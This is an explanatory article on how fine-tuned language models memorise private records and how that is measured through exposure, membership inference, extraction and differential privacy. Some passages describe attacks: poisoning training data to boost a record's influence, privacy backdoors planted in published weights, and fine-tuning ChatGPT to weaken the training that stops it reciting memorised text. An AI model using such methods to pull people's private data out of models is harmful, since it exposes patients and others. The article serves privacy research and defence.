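# How fine-tuning on sensitive data makes language models memorise individual records, and what amplifies it

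## What it means for a fine-tuned model to memorise a record

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a very large, general collection of text, which is called pretraining. Another organisation may then train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset of its own, which is called fine-tuning. That dataset is often confidential, such as patient notes, emails, hiring files or support tickets. The fine-tuned model can store details of individual records, such as one patient's note, and later reproduce them for people who have no right to see them.

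Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on ten thousand patient notes so that it will suggest diagnoses, and then sells other practices access to it over the internet. The clinic wants the model to learn which symptoms go with which diagnoses. Ordinary training tends to teach the model this, but it also tends to make the model reproduce individual notes. A user who types the opening lines of one patient's note could then get the rest of it back, which the clinic does not want.

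Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, ran a similar experiment with 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. After fine-tuning, one of their models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, put the right diagnosis first in 54.8% of test cases, up from 48.6%. The same model's outputs on its training records also contained 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details that US privacy law covers. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Many of these items, such as ages, would not identify anyone on their own. But the team also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source notes and found 98 sensitive items outside the usual legal categories, including histories of substance use and family trauma. The sensitive span, the part of a record that must stay private,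 can therefore include much more than a name or a phone number.

### How a record gets into the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and billions of adjustable numbers called weights determine those probabilities. Training compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next. For a record with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, the next-token loss is

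$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is high when the model gave the true text a low probability. After each small batch of records, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

The training loss measures prediction error on a patient's phone number in the same way as on grammar. Suppose each of a clinic's notes ends with a random four-digit patient code. The model can learn from other notes that a code belongs there and has four digits, but not which code it is. If it knows only the format, it spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 possibilities, and its loss is about 13.3 bits on every code. It can reduce that loss only by storing which code goes with which patient.

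*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this difference with synthetic job-applicant files. Each file includes a portal number computed from other details in the file by an unstated rule. Models learned an easy rule within a few epochs and memorised almost nothing if training stopped at the right moment. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models lowered the loss the only other way they could, by memorising which number went with each applicant's name and ID.

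Memorisation, then, is storage in the weights of information specific to one record, beyond what the other records would teach. The cleanest way to put a number on it is counterfactual. Train many models on random parts of the dataset, and compare those that saw record $x$ with those that did not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x) \mid x \text{ in training}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x) \mid x \text{ not in training}\right].$$

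Whatever the model learns about $x$ from the rest of the data appears in both terms and cancels. Computing this difference takes many training runs, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead split the dataset into two halves, train one model on each, and subtract. On average over random splits, the result equals the counterfactual quantity, though any single pair of models gives a noisy estimate.

How much a fine-tuned model can store depends partly on how many numbers the training can change. Full fine-tuning updates all of the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA of rank 8 trains two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. LoRA is popular because it needs fewer computing resources, but it also limits how much the model can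 store of both useful patterns and private details.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

"Memorised", "extracted" and "identified as training data" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) makes the main distinction, between memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Extraction means getting the model to output memorised training text. It implies memorisation because, as *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal analysis of generative AI, points out, the text could be nowhere other than in the model's parameters.

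A model can memorise a record that a simple prompt won't extract. In one experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted a sentence containing a random nine-digit number in the training data of a small language model. The trained model gave that number the highest probability of all billion possibilities, about fifteen times that of the runner-up. But a user who typed the start of the sentence and took the most likely digit each time would have missed it, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the planted number began with 2. A user who already knew the first few digits, or who used a better search method, could have recovered the rest.

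Membership inference requires much less than extraction. The attacker already holds all or part of a record and wants to decide from the model's behaviour whether that record was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must then say which kind of record it is. The simplest strategy is to check whether the model's loss on the record is low, because models tend to give their training data a higher probability than similar unseen text. In stronger strategies, the attacker trains comparison models with and without the record to learn what loss to expect in each case.

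*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) treats all of these attacks as one guessing game in which only the list of candidate answers changes. For membership inference, the list has two entries, "this record" and "no such record". For extracting a well-formatted secret such as a card number, the list holds every value the secret could take. Attribute inference falls between the two. The attacker knows most of a person's record and guesses a missing field, such as a survey answer.

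Extraction and membership inference harm the person in the record differently. Extraction discloses the record's content, such as a diagnosis or phone number. Membership inference discloses only that the person was in the dataset, so the harm depends on the dataset. It may be harmless for a model trained on the general population, but *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from blood tests how well an anti-cancer immunotherapy will work. Identifying someone as a member of that training set reveals that they have cancer. The attacker may not need the full record. In emergency-department data, some patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only basic details such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

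A memorised record does no immediate harm if no one knows how to extract it, but it is still stored in the model's weights. If the clinic publishes the model or a thief copies it, anyone who has the weights can try new extraction methods for as long as they like.

### Extraction from a true prefix, and the 50-token convention

The standard way to test for extraction is to give the model everything in a real training record before the part of interest (the true prefix) and check whether it continues with the true text. This assumes the attacker already has part of the record, such as a copy with the names blacked out.

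The amount of memorisation a test finds depends heavily on what the tester accepts as a hit. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries and prompted them with the 50 tokens before a person's name. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced the correct name 6 times before fine-tuning and 6 times after. When the team accepted any name in the dataset, the count rose from 945 before fine-tuning to 4,803 after. The looser count does reflect a real effect of fine-tuning, but it also includes names that a model can produce without having been trained on the summaries.

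Testers can also measure extraction by probability. The probability that a model produces an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so testers can compute it in one pass through the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1%.

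For long text such as articles, books or whole notes, researchers conventionally require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, because matches that long rarely happen through predictability alone. If every token in a passage has a 90% chance, a model will reproduce ten tokens in a row about 35% of the time, but fifty in a row only about 0.5% of the time. To measure false positives among short matches, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the model OLMo 2 32B passages from Wikipedia, some from its training data and some written too late to be in it. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent ten-token extractions were false positives. Researchers still dispute some prominent results that rest on short matches.

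A prompt that contains or hints at the answer invalidates a test of memorisation, however long the reproduced text is. A capable chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

Most sensitive spans are far shorter than 50 tokens, so the convention is of little use for a phone number or a patient code. For such short secrets, the evidence of memorisation has to come from how hard the secret is to guess.

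### Exposure

For short secrets, Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the canary, an artificial secret that the tester plants in the training data. Because the tester drew it at random, the rest of the data cannot help the model predict it, and the tester knows every value it could have taken. After training, the tester sorts all the possible values by the probability the model gives them and looks up the rank of the true one. Exposure turns this rank into bits:

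$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible values}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true value}).$$

The clinic's four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the true code first, exposure is the maximum possible, $\log_2(10{,}000)$, or about 13.3 bits. If it ranks the code 100th, exposure is $\log_2(10{,}000/100) = \log_2(100)$, or about 6.6 bits.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure (bits) | Position of an attacker who guesses in the model's order |
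|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | Right on the first guess |
| 10 | 10.0 | Right on the tenth guess |
| 100 | 6.6 | Needs 100 guesses |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | Needs 1,000 guesses |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | No better off than without the model |
| 10,000 | 0 | Tries every other code first |

Each halving of the rank adds one bit of exposure. The row for rank 5,000 gives a baseline for reading published results, because a model that has memorised nothing will still show a median exposure of about 1 bit.

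Exposure values are comparable only between secrets with the same number of possible values. For a nine-digit secret, the maximum exposure is about 30 bits and rank 100 gives about 23, although the attacker needs the same 100 guesses as in the four-digit case. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rank real sensitive spans against at most 63 decoys, so exposure in their experiments cannot exceed 6 bits.

Exposure also measures only rank. The nine-digit number in the 2018 experiment had the highest possible exposure, but a naive prompt still would not have produced it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a canary study of fine-tuning, reports exposure and exact recovery separately.

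### Why an average can hide a few exposed people

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, warns that exposure becomes confusing when testers average it over several canaries. Suppose the clinic plants ten four-digit codes. Nine have the chance-level exposure of 1 bit, and one is fully exposed at 13.3 bits. The average of 2.2 bits looks like a slight leak across all ten, when one code has leaked completely and the other nine are safe.

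The same thing happens with membership inference, as the standard example from Carlini, Chien and colleagues shows. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user, so the two attacks have the same average accuracy. Attack B is useless, but attack A, run against a clinic with 10,000 patients, exposes ten of them with certainty.

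In practice, the simple loss-based attack was 60% accurate on an image classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be in the training set, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came from identifying images that were *not* in the training set, which doesn't violate anyone's privacy.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of members the attack correctly identifies when it wrongly flags very few non-members, typically 0.1% of them or fewer. The false-positive rate has to be this low because non-members can far outnumber members. Suppose an attacker tests a million residents of a city, 10,000 of whom are patients of the clinic, and the attack correctly flags 1,000 of those patients. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it also flags 99,000 other people,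 so only 1% of the people it flags are patients. At 0.1%, it flags 990 other people, so about half are patients.

Memorisation is also uneven in real medical data. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models for each of seven medical datasets, on random subsets of the patients, to measure the attack's success on each patient. The attack did little better than guessing over a whole dataset, but it succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients. That group grew with larger models. In a set of skin images, it went from nobody with the smallest network to about one patient in ten with a large pretrained one. These models were classifiers of images, heart traces and health records, so we can infer little about language models from the exact shares. But averages can hide heavy memorisation in language models too. In the books study by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, most of the language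 models had memorised hardly anything of most of the 200 books, while Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

### The clinic's own records and text learned earlier

When a fine-tuned model outputs private text, the text may come from the fine-tuning data or from earlier training on general data. If the model was fine-tuned on a clinic's records, the people at risk are the clinic's patients in the first case and people the clinic has never heard of in the second.

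Fine-tuning can expose material that a model memorised in earlier training without adding to it. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then recovered passages of *New York Times* articles that had been in OpenAI's earlier training data. The fine-tuning had weakened the training that normally keeps ChatGPT from reciting memorised text.

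Text memorised earlier also tends to survive later training. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a medical model that its developers had trained on clinical guidelines, before and after further fine-tuning on exam questions. The share of tests in which it reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of the guidelines fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. A fine-tuned model can thus leak both its earlier training data and its fine-tuning data. Telling them apart requires checking the output against the fine-tuning data and running the same prompts on the model from before fine-tuning. This check is incomplete when the pretraining data are secret. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), lists how to attribute memorisation to one stage or the other as an open question.

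### Who might amplify leakage

So far the leak has been a side effect. Amplification is any change to the data, the weights or the training that makes records leak more than ordinary fine-tuning would. Several parties around the clinic could bring it about, for quite different reasons:

- An auditor, inside the clinic or hired by it, plants canaries and repeats some of them many times to find out how much repetition it takes before they leak. Google's engineers tested Smart Compose, the feature that completes sentences in emails, in this way. The secrets are artificial, so nobody suffers if they come out.
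- The owner may want some facts to stick, such as drug doses or treatment guidelines. Li and colleagues call this beneficial memorisation and recommend strengthening it. The difficulty is that training harder on a dataset fixes the patients' details along with the guidelines, unless the owner can separate the two.
- A data contributor, perhaps a partner hospital or a patient who sends messages through the clinic's website, can add chosen examples to the training set. This is data poisoning. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues study, the contributor adds the examples once, has no other influence on the training, and afterwards only queries the finished model to learn about other people's records. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the trained model, still holds when some of the data are poisoned.
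- A supplier of weights or code acts before the clinic's data arrive. Whoever publishes the pretrained model can hide a change in it that makes it leak the data of its later fine-tuning, a so-called privacy backdoor. Whoever writes the training software can make the finished model carry training data out.

This list leaves out ordinary customers of the clinic's service because they can exploit a leak but can't enlarge it. They can enlarge it if the clinic lets them fine-tune the model, as OpenAI let its customers do in the *New York Times* case.

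## Theory: why rare records are memorised and what limits leakage

Image and text classifiers often get 95% to 100% of their training examples right but only 50% to 80% of new ones. General patterns alone would not give such high training scores, so the models must also memorise the answers to examples that no pattern explains, some of them mislabelled. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that on many kinds of data, a training method that avoids this memorisation will be less accurate. Machine-learning theorists had long treated memorisation as a defect that a well-tuned method would avoid.

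### The long-tail argument

In most large datasets, a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. The argument depends on this pattern, known as a long tail. Among the clinic's 10,000 notes, thousands might concern back pain or high blood pressure, while several hundred conditions might appear in only one note each.

A condition that appears in only one note may affect one patient in 10,000. The clinic can then expect roughly one more case among its next 10,000 patients, and a model that stored the first diagnosis has a better chance of getting the second one right. But if the condition affects one person in ten million, storing the diagnosis will almost never help. Nobody can tell from a single note which is true. Failing to store a useful diagnosis harms accuracy much more than storing a useless one, so the most accurate method stores both.

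Feldman turns this reasoning into a bound. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a kind of case in the population and $n$ the number of training examples. If a kind of case has appeared exactly once in the training data, its expected frequency is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where the averages run over all the frequencies that a kind of case might have. The model's expected error rate then satisfies

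$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong}.$$

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of case, and the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error rate. With ten possible answers, a model that guesses on these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

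The same formula shows when memorisation is unnecessary. If every kind of case has a frequency either well above or well below $1/n$, then $\tau_1$ is close to zero and a model loses almost nothing by ignoring examples that appear only once.

### Measuring memorisation by leaving an example out

To connect fitting with memorising, Feldman defines memorisation for a single labelled example. Let $S$ be the training set, $x_i$ an example, $y_i$ its label and $h$ the model that training produces. Then

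$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\left[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S\right] - \Pr\left[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i\right].$$

The probabilities come from the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples. Suppose the clinic trains its model many times. If 95% of the models trained with a certain note predict its diagnosis correctly, and 5% of those trained without it do, the note's memorisation value is 0.9. This value is based on the same idea as the counterfactual measure for language models, but it uses the chance of a correct label instead of the log-probability of a text.

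Computing this value directly for every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer. They trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the classifiers that had seen a given image with those that had not. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

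That difference is modest, but the long-tail argument also leads to a more specific prediction. If memorising a rare example helps with later cases of the same kind, memorising one training image should sometimes greatly improve accuracy on one particular test image. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images in ImageNet. The pairs involved 2.9% of the test images, most of which depended on a single training image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they retrained without the training images in such pairs. Accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy.

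Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. The pairs with the strongest effects were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so a model that had memorised one would recognise the other. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs, as the theory predicts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

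### Why this does not justify storing a phone number

The theory assumes that fitting one example changes the model's predictions on other cases of the same kind, so it applies much better to a rare diagnosis than to a phone number. A model that learns the diagnosis in one unusual note may recognise the same condition in the next patient with those symptoms, but learning the first patient's phone number does not help it predict anyone else's.

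A language model predicts every token, so each digit of the phone number is formally a label like any other. But storing the digits lowers the loss on new text only if the same number appears again, for example in a later note about the same patient. Storing them does not help the model predict notes about new patients.

Training cannot use this distinction, because it lowers the loss on every token alike. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, notes that models tend to memorise all examples from the tail of the distribution, although only some of them help with any test case. A developer who tunes training for the best accuracy on rare diagnoses will therefore tend to get a model that also memorises phone numbers.

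People can often make the distinction that the training program can't. Under this theory, the clinic could delete phone numbers and patient codes before training without losing accuracy on diagnoses. The choice is harder when the sensitive text is also the useful part of the record. For example, the only note on a rare disease may improve the model because it contains the diagnosis that the patient wants to keep private.

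However, theory does sometimes require a model to store irrelevant details. Feldman cites later work by Brown, Bun and others, who showed that for some data distributions a model must store information about whole examples, not only their labels, to be close to optimal. These proofs don't show that a medical model needs to store its patients' phone numbers, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such proofs carry over to typical datasets.

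### How much a model has room to store

A model can store only a limited amount of information, and a shortage of room could in principle protect individual records. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random data. Random data have no patterns to learn, so a model can improve its predictions only by memorising the data. For example, a model that has fully memorised one of the clinic's four-digit codes has stored about 13.3 bits.

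*How much can language models memorize?*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, estimates that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter (adjustable weight). The estimate comes from training hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Models trained on ordinary text memorised it until they reached this capacity. With larger datasets, they memorised less of the specific data and began to generalise. Membership inference and extraction also became harder as the dataset grew relative to the model.

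A fine-tuning set is usually far too small to provide this protection. Suppose the clinic's 10,000 notes have 500 tokens each, and that 3 bits per token remain unpredictable to a model already trained on medical English. The notes then contain 15 million bits of new information. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store 28.8 billion bits, nearly 2,000 times as much.

This comparison overstates the free space, because pretraining has already filled much of the model with other material. Morris and colleagues trained their models from scratch and did not measure how much room pretraining leaves. But fine-tuning can overwrite some of that material, and one thousandth of the model's capacity would hold the clinic's notes almost twice over.

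LoRA leaves less room for memorisation, though perhaps still plenty for short secrets. The 10,000 patient codes amount to about 133,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 65,536 trainable parameters of a rank-8 LoRA on one 4,096-row matrix could hold about 236,000 bits. The number of bits per parameter may well be different for LoRA, and it varies between experiments even without LoRA. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and a different family of small models, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the same LoRA matrices would hold fewer than half of the codes. However, developers usually add LoRA to dozens of matrices at once.

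Capacity only sets an upper limit on how much a model can memorise. A model with room for every note may still store few of them if training stops early, so leakage depends mostly on how the clinic trains the model. The attacks that Morris and colleagues used measure only average risk.

### The target reference advantage

The two-halves comparison that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use to estimate memorisation also works token by token. The model whose half contains the record is the target, and the other, trained with the same settings, is the reference. The target reference advantage of a token $x_t$ is

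$$\text{TRA}_t = \log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a patient's code is a single token. The reference model has learned the format and gives the true code a probability of 1 in 10,000, while the target model gives it 1 in 2. The target is therefore 5,000 times as likely to output the code, a target reference advantage of about 12.3 bits. For a common medical phrase, both models give similar probabilities, so the advantage is close to zero.

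If the clinic used the model from before fine-tuning as the reference, every improvement in diagnosis would look like memorisation. A reference trained on the other half of the notes has also learned to diagnose, so this improvement cancels out. The method assumes that each patient's details appear in only one half. If a patient has notes in both, both models can store the phone number, and the comparison will not detect the memorisation.

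Averaged over all the tokens that the model trains on, the target reference advantage equals a quantity that developers already track, the generalisation gap. This is the loss on new records minus the loss on training records. The derivation is short. Write $L(\theta, x)$ for the average next-token loss of model $\theta$ on record $x$. Since loss is negative log-probability, the average advantage over the tokens of $x$ is

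$$\text{TRA}(x) = L(\text{ref}, x) - L(\text{target}, x).$$

Now pick $x$ at random from the target's half. The expected value of the second term is the target's training loss. The reference never saw $x$, so for the reference $x$ is simply a new record from the same source, and the expected value of the first term is the reference's loss on new records. The two models had the same training procedure and the same amount of data, and chance decided which half each one got. Their expected losses on new records are therefore equal, and

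$$\mathbb{E}[\text{TRA}(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss on new records}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{loss on training records}].$$

Feldman proves the corresponding result for labels. The average memorisation value equals the average gap between training and test accuracy, apart from a negligible correction for training on one example fewer, so a large gap is a sign of memorisation.

A model with a small gap can still leak private data. If a 500-token note contains one stored code with an advantage of 12.3 bits, and the other 499 tokens show no difference, the average is only 0.025 bits per token. The clinic would hardly notice this in its training curves, even though the model outputs the code half the time. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compute the advantage on the sensitive spans separately.

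### Why extra copies do not help a membership attacker

Making the model memorise a record more strongly, for example by planting extra copies of it in the training data, doesn't help an attacker with membership inference. After training on the planted copies, the model will give the record a high probability whether or not the clinic also had it, so a high probability is no longer evidence that the clinic had it.

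Tramèr and colleagues describe this as the difference between memorisation and influence. A record's influence is how much its presence changes the model's behaviour, and a membership attacker needs to increase it. They use "memorisation" loosely here, to mean that the model predicts the record with high confidence. Under the leave-one-out definition, planting copies reduces memorisation of the clinic's own record, because the model could learn the same contents from the copies.

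They show how an attacker can increase a record's influence, using the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is much simpler than a neural network. It stores all its training examples and labels a new case by majority vote among the $k$ most similar ones. Suppose $k$ is 5 and the attacker wants to know whether the data includes a certain patient, whose true label is "ill". Normally the patient's nearest neighbours might all be labelled "ill" too, so the classifier would answer "ill" with or without this patient's record.

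The attacker adds four exact copies of the patient's record, two labelled "ill" and two labelled "healthy". The attacker also adds a fifth, nearly identical record labelled "healthy", and then asks the classifier about the patient.

| Is the patient's own record in the data? | The five nearest examples | Votes for "ill" | Votes for "healthy" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Four planted copies and the patient's record | 3 | 2 | Ill |
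| No | Four planted copies and the slightly different record | 2 | 3 | Healthy |

The patient's record now breaks the tie, so the attacker can tell with certainty whether it is in the training data. The record's leave-one-out memorisation value has gone from 0 to 1, whereas five correctly labelled copies would have left it at 0.

This attack requires the attacker to know the patient's record exactly, and it fails if another record is closer to the patient's than the slightly different one. Training a neural network also involves too much randomness for one record to switch an answer on and off so cleanly. An attacker can still try to increase a record's average influence, and experiments with poisoned training data show that this can work well.

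Whether an amplification method works therefore depends on the goal. An owner who wants a model to remember drug doses can repeat them in the training data, because it doesn't matter which copy the model learns from. An attacker who wants to extract an unknown phone number can't plant copies of it, and has to find other ways to make the model reveal the clinic's copy.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

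Differential privacy puts a ceiling on the influence of every record. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible results of training. A training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can raise the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance beyond that limit, which developers usually set far below 1%.

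The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $D$ contain the patient's record and $D'$ be the same dataset without it, and let $O$ be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The left-hand probability is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate, so

$$\text{true-positive rate} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

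Applying the definition to the models for which the attacker answers "not a member" gives a second limit, which matters when $\varepsilon$ is large. The table shows the tighter of the two limits, with $\delta$ ignored.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
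| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, even the best possible attack can hardly identify anyone reliably. At $\varepsilon = 8$, there is almost no guarantee against membership inference. An attack on such a model may still fail, but the mathematics no longer rules out its success. Trials of defences are needed to show how much private training leaks in practice.

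The limit holds for any attacker, however much they know. It also holds for poisoned data, because the definition covers every pair of datasets, including those with the attacker's planted examples. The nearest-neighbour attack has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero, which no value of $\varepsilon$ allows unless $\delta$ is 1, so a plain nearest-neighbour classifier is not differentially private.

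However, the guarantee normally applies to one record, and a patient may have several. Ignoring $\delta$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $4\varepsilon$ for four. If the clinic trains with $\varepsilon = 1$ per note, a patient with four notes is protected only at $\varepsilon = 4$, and the highest possible true-positive rate at 1% false positives rises from 2.7% to 55%.

Differentially private training can protect a long random secret from extraction even when it gives almost no guarantee of hiding whether a patient was in the dataset. An attacker with no access to the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit code on the first try. By a theorem of Feldman's, access to the model raises that chance to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/10{,}000 + \delta$. For $\varepsilon = 8$ this bound is about 30%, which is poor protection. For a random nine-digit number it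 is about three in a million, plus $\delta$.

Differential privacy restricts the storage of rare diagnoses just as it does phone numbers, so by the long-tail argument it must reduce accuracy. The reduction is larger for groups with fewer records. Feldman calculates it for a problem with ten possible answers and 5,000 kinds of case, with a limit on memorisation equivalent to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.8. The limit adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error rate with 50,000 training examples and about 3.5 with 10,000. Feldman suggests that developers could give smaller groups a looser privacy budget to even out the accuracy, if the benefit to those groups justifies the greater privacy risk.

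## Experiments on training settings: duration, learning rate, data size and repetition

Theory can identify which records are most useful for a model to memorise and put an upper bound on how much it could store. The amount it actually stores depends on ordinary choices, such as how long the clinic trains the model and how many notes it uses. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied these choices one at a time, then used the results to design a training penalty that discourages memorisation.

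### Three datasets and a closed-book test

The team fine-tuned small open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on three kinds of record:

- About 6,500 real student essays. The curators of this public collection had replaced names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details with invented ones, and marked where they were. The model learns to predict every token of an essay.
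- About 4,400 synthetic job-applicant files. A language model wrote the hiring paperwork around placeholders, and a script filled in invented contact details. The model reads a file and fills in the applicant's email address, phone number and postal address.
- Up to 4,000 published clinical cases, each with an invented patient identifier. The model reads a case and names the diagnosis.

A model that gives the right phone number may be copying it from the applicant's file. To test memorisation, the team therefore removes the file and leaves only the applicant's name and application number, or removes the case and leaves only the patient identifier. A correct answer then has to come from the weights. The essays don't come with questions, so for them the team measures how well the model predicts each sensitive span from text that doesn't already contain it.

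Each span gets four scores. Two of them are exposure and the target reference advantage. The probability score is the average probability per token that the model gives to the exact span. The score called loss++ adjusts each token's log-probability for how certain the model is at that position:

$$\text{loss++} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

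Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the span, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions. This adjustment fails when the model is almost certain, because a fully memorised span then scores close to zero. Only the target reference advantage needs a second model, so an attacker who has just the released model could use the other three scores.

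To summarise each score, the team computes the AUC, the chance that a random span from the training data scores higher than a random span from held-out records. It then rescales this to

$$\text{nAUC} = 2\left|\text{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Like any average, this can hide a few badly exposed people. The essays have only 48 held-out spans, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

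Such experiments can show which settings cause changes in memorisation, because the team knows which secrets each model saw and changes one setting at a time. The memorisation rates don't carry over to deployed models, which are usually much larger and trained on real people's details in less orderly text. Some comparisons also use only 20 secrets, and with so few, chance alone can produce an nAUC of 0.26.

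### Training past the validation minimum

Developers usually hold some records out of training and compute the loss on them after each epoch. This validation loss falls while the model learns general patterns, and later rises as the model fits details that don't help with new records. Early stopping ends training at the lowest point, the validation minimum.

In the large majority of comparisons, the models memorised more when training continued past the epoch of the validation minimum. Memorisation kept rising until roughly ten times that epoch, then levelled off. If the minimum came after 3 epochs, for example, memorisation would rise until about epoch 30.

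The table shows averages over 35 combinations of dataset size and task difficulty, all with the applicant files and a 160-million-parameter model.

| Measure | At the validation minimum | After further training | Combinations in which it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a training secret relative to an unseen one | 2.6 times | 111.6 times | 32 of 35 |
| Exposure (bits, at most 6) | 2.36 | 3.60 | 33 of 35 |
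| Training secrets ranked first among the decoys | 8.0% | 27.1% | 32 of 35 |
| AUC on the secret alone | 0.73 | 0.88 | 33 of 35 |
| AUC on all tokens of the example | 0.45 | 0.65 | 24 of 35 |

An auditor who scored whole examples would have missed much of the leak.

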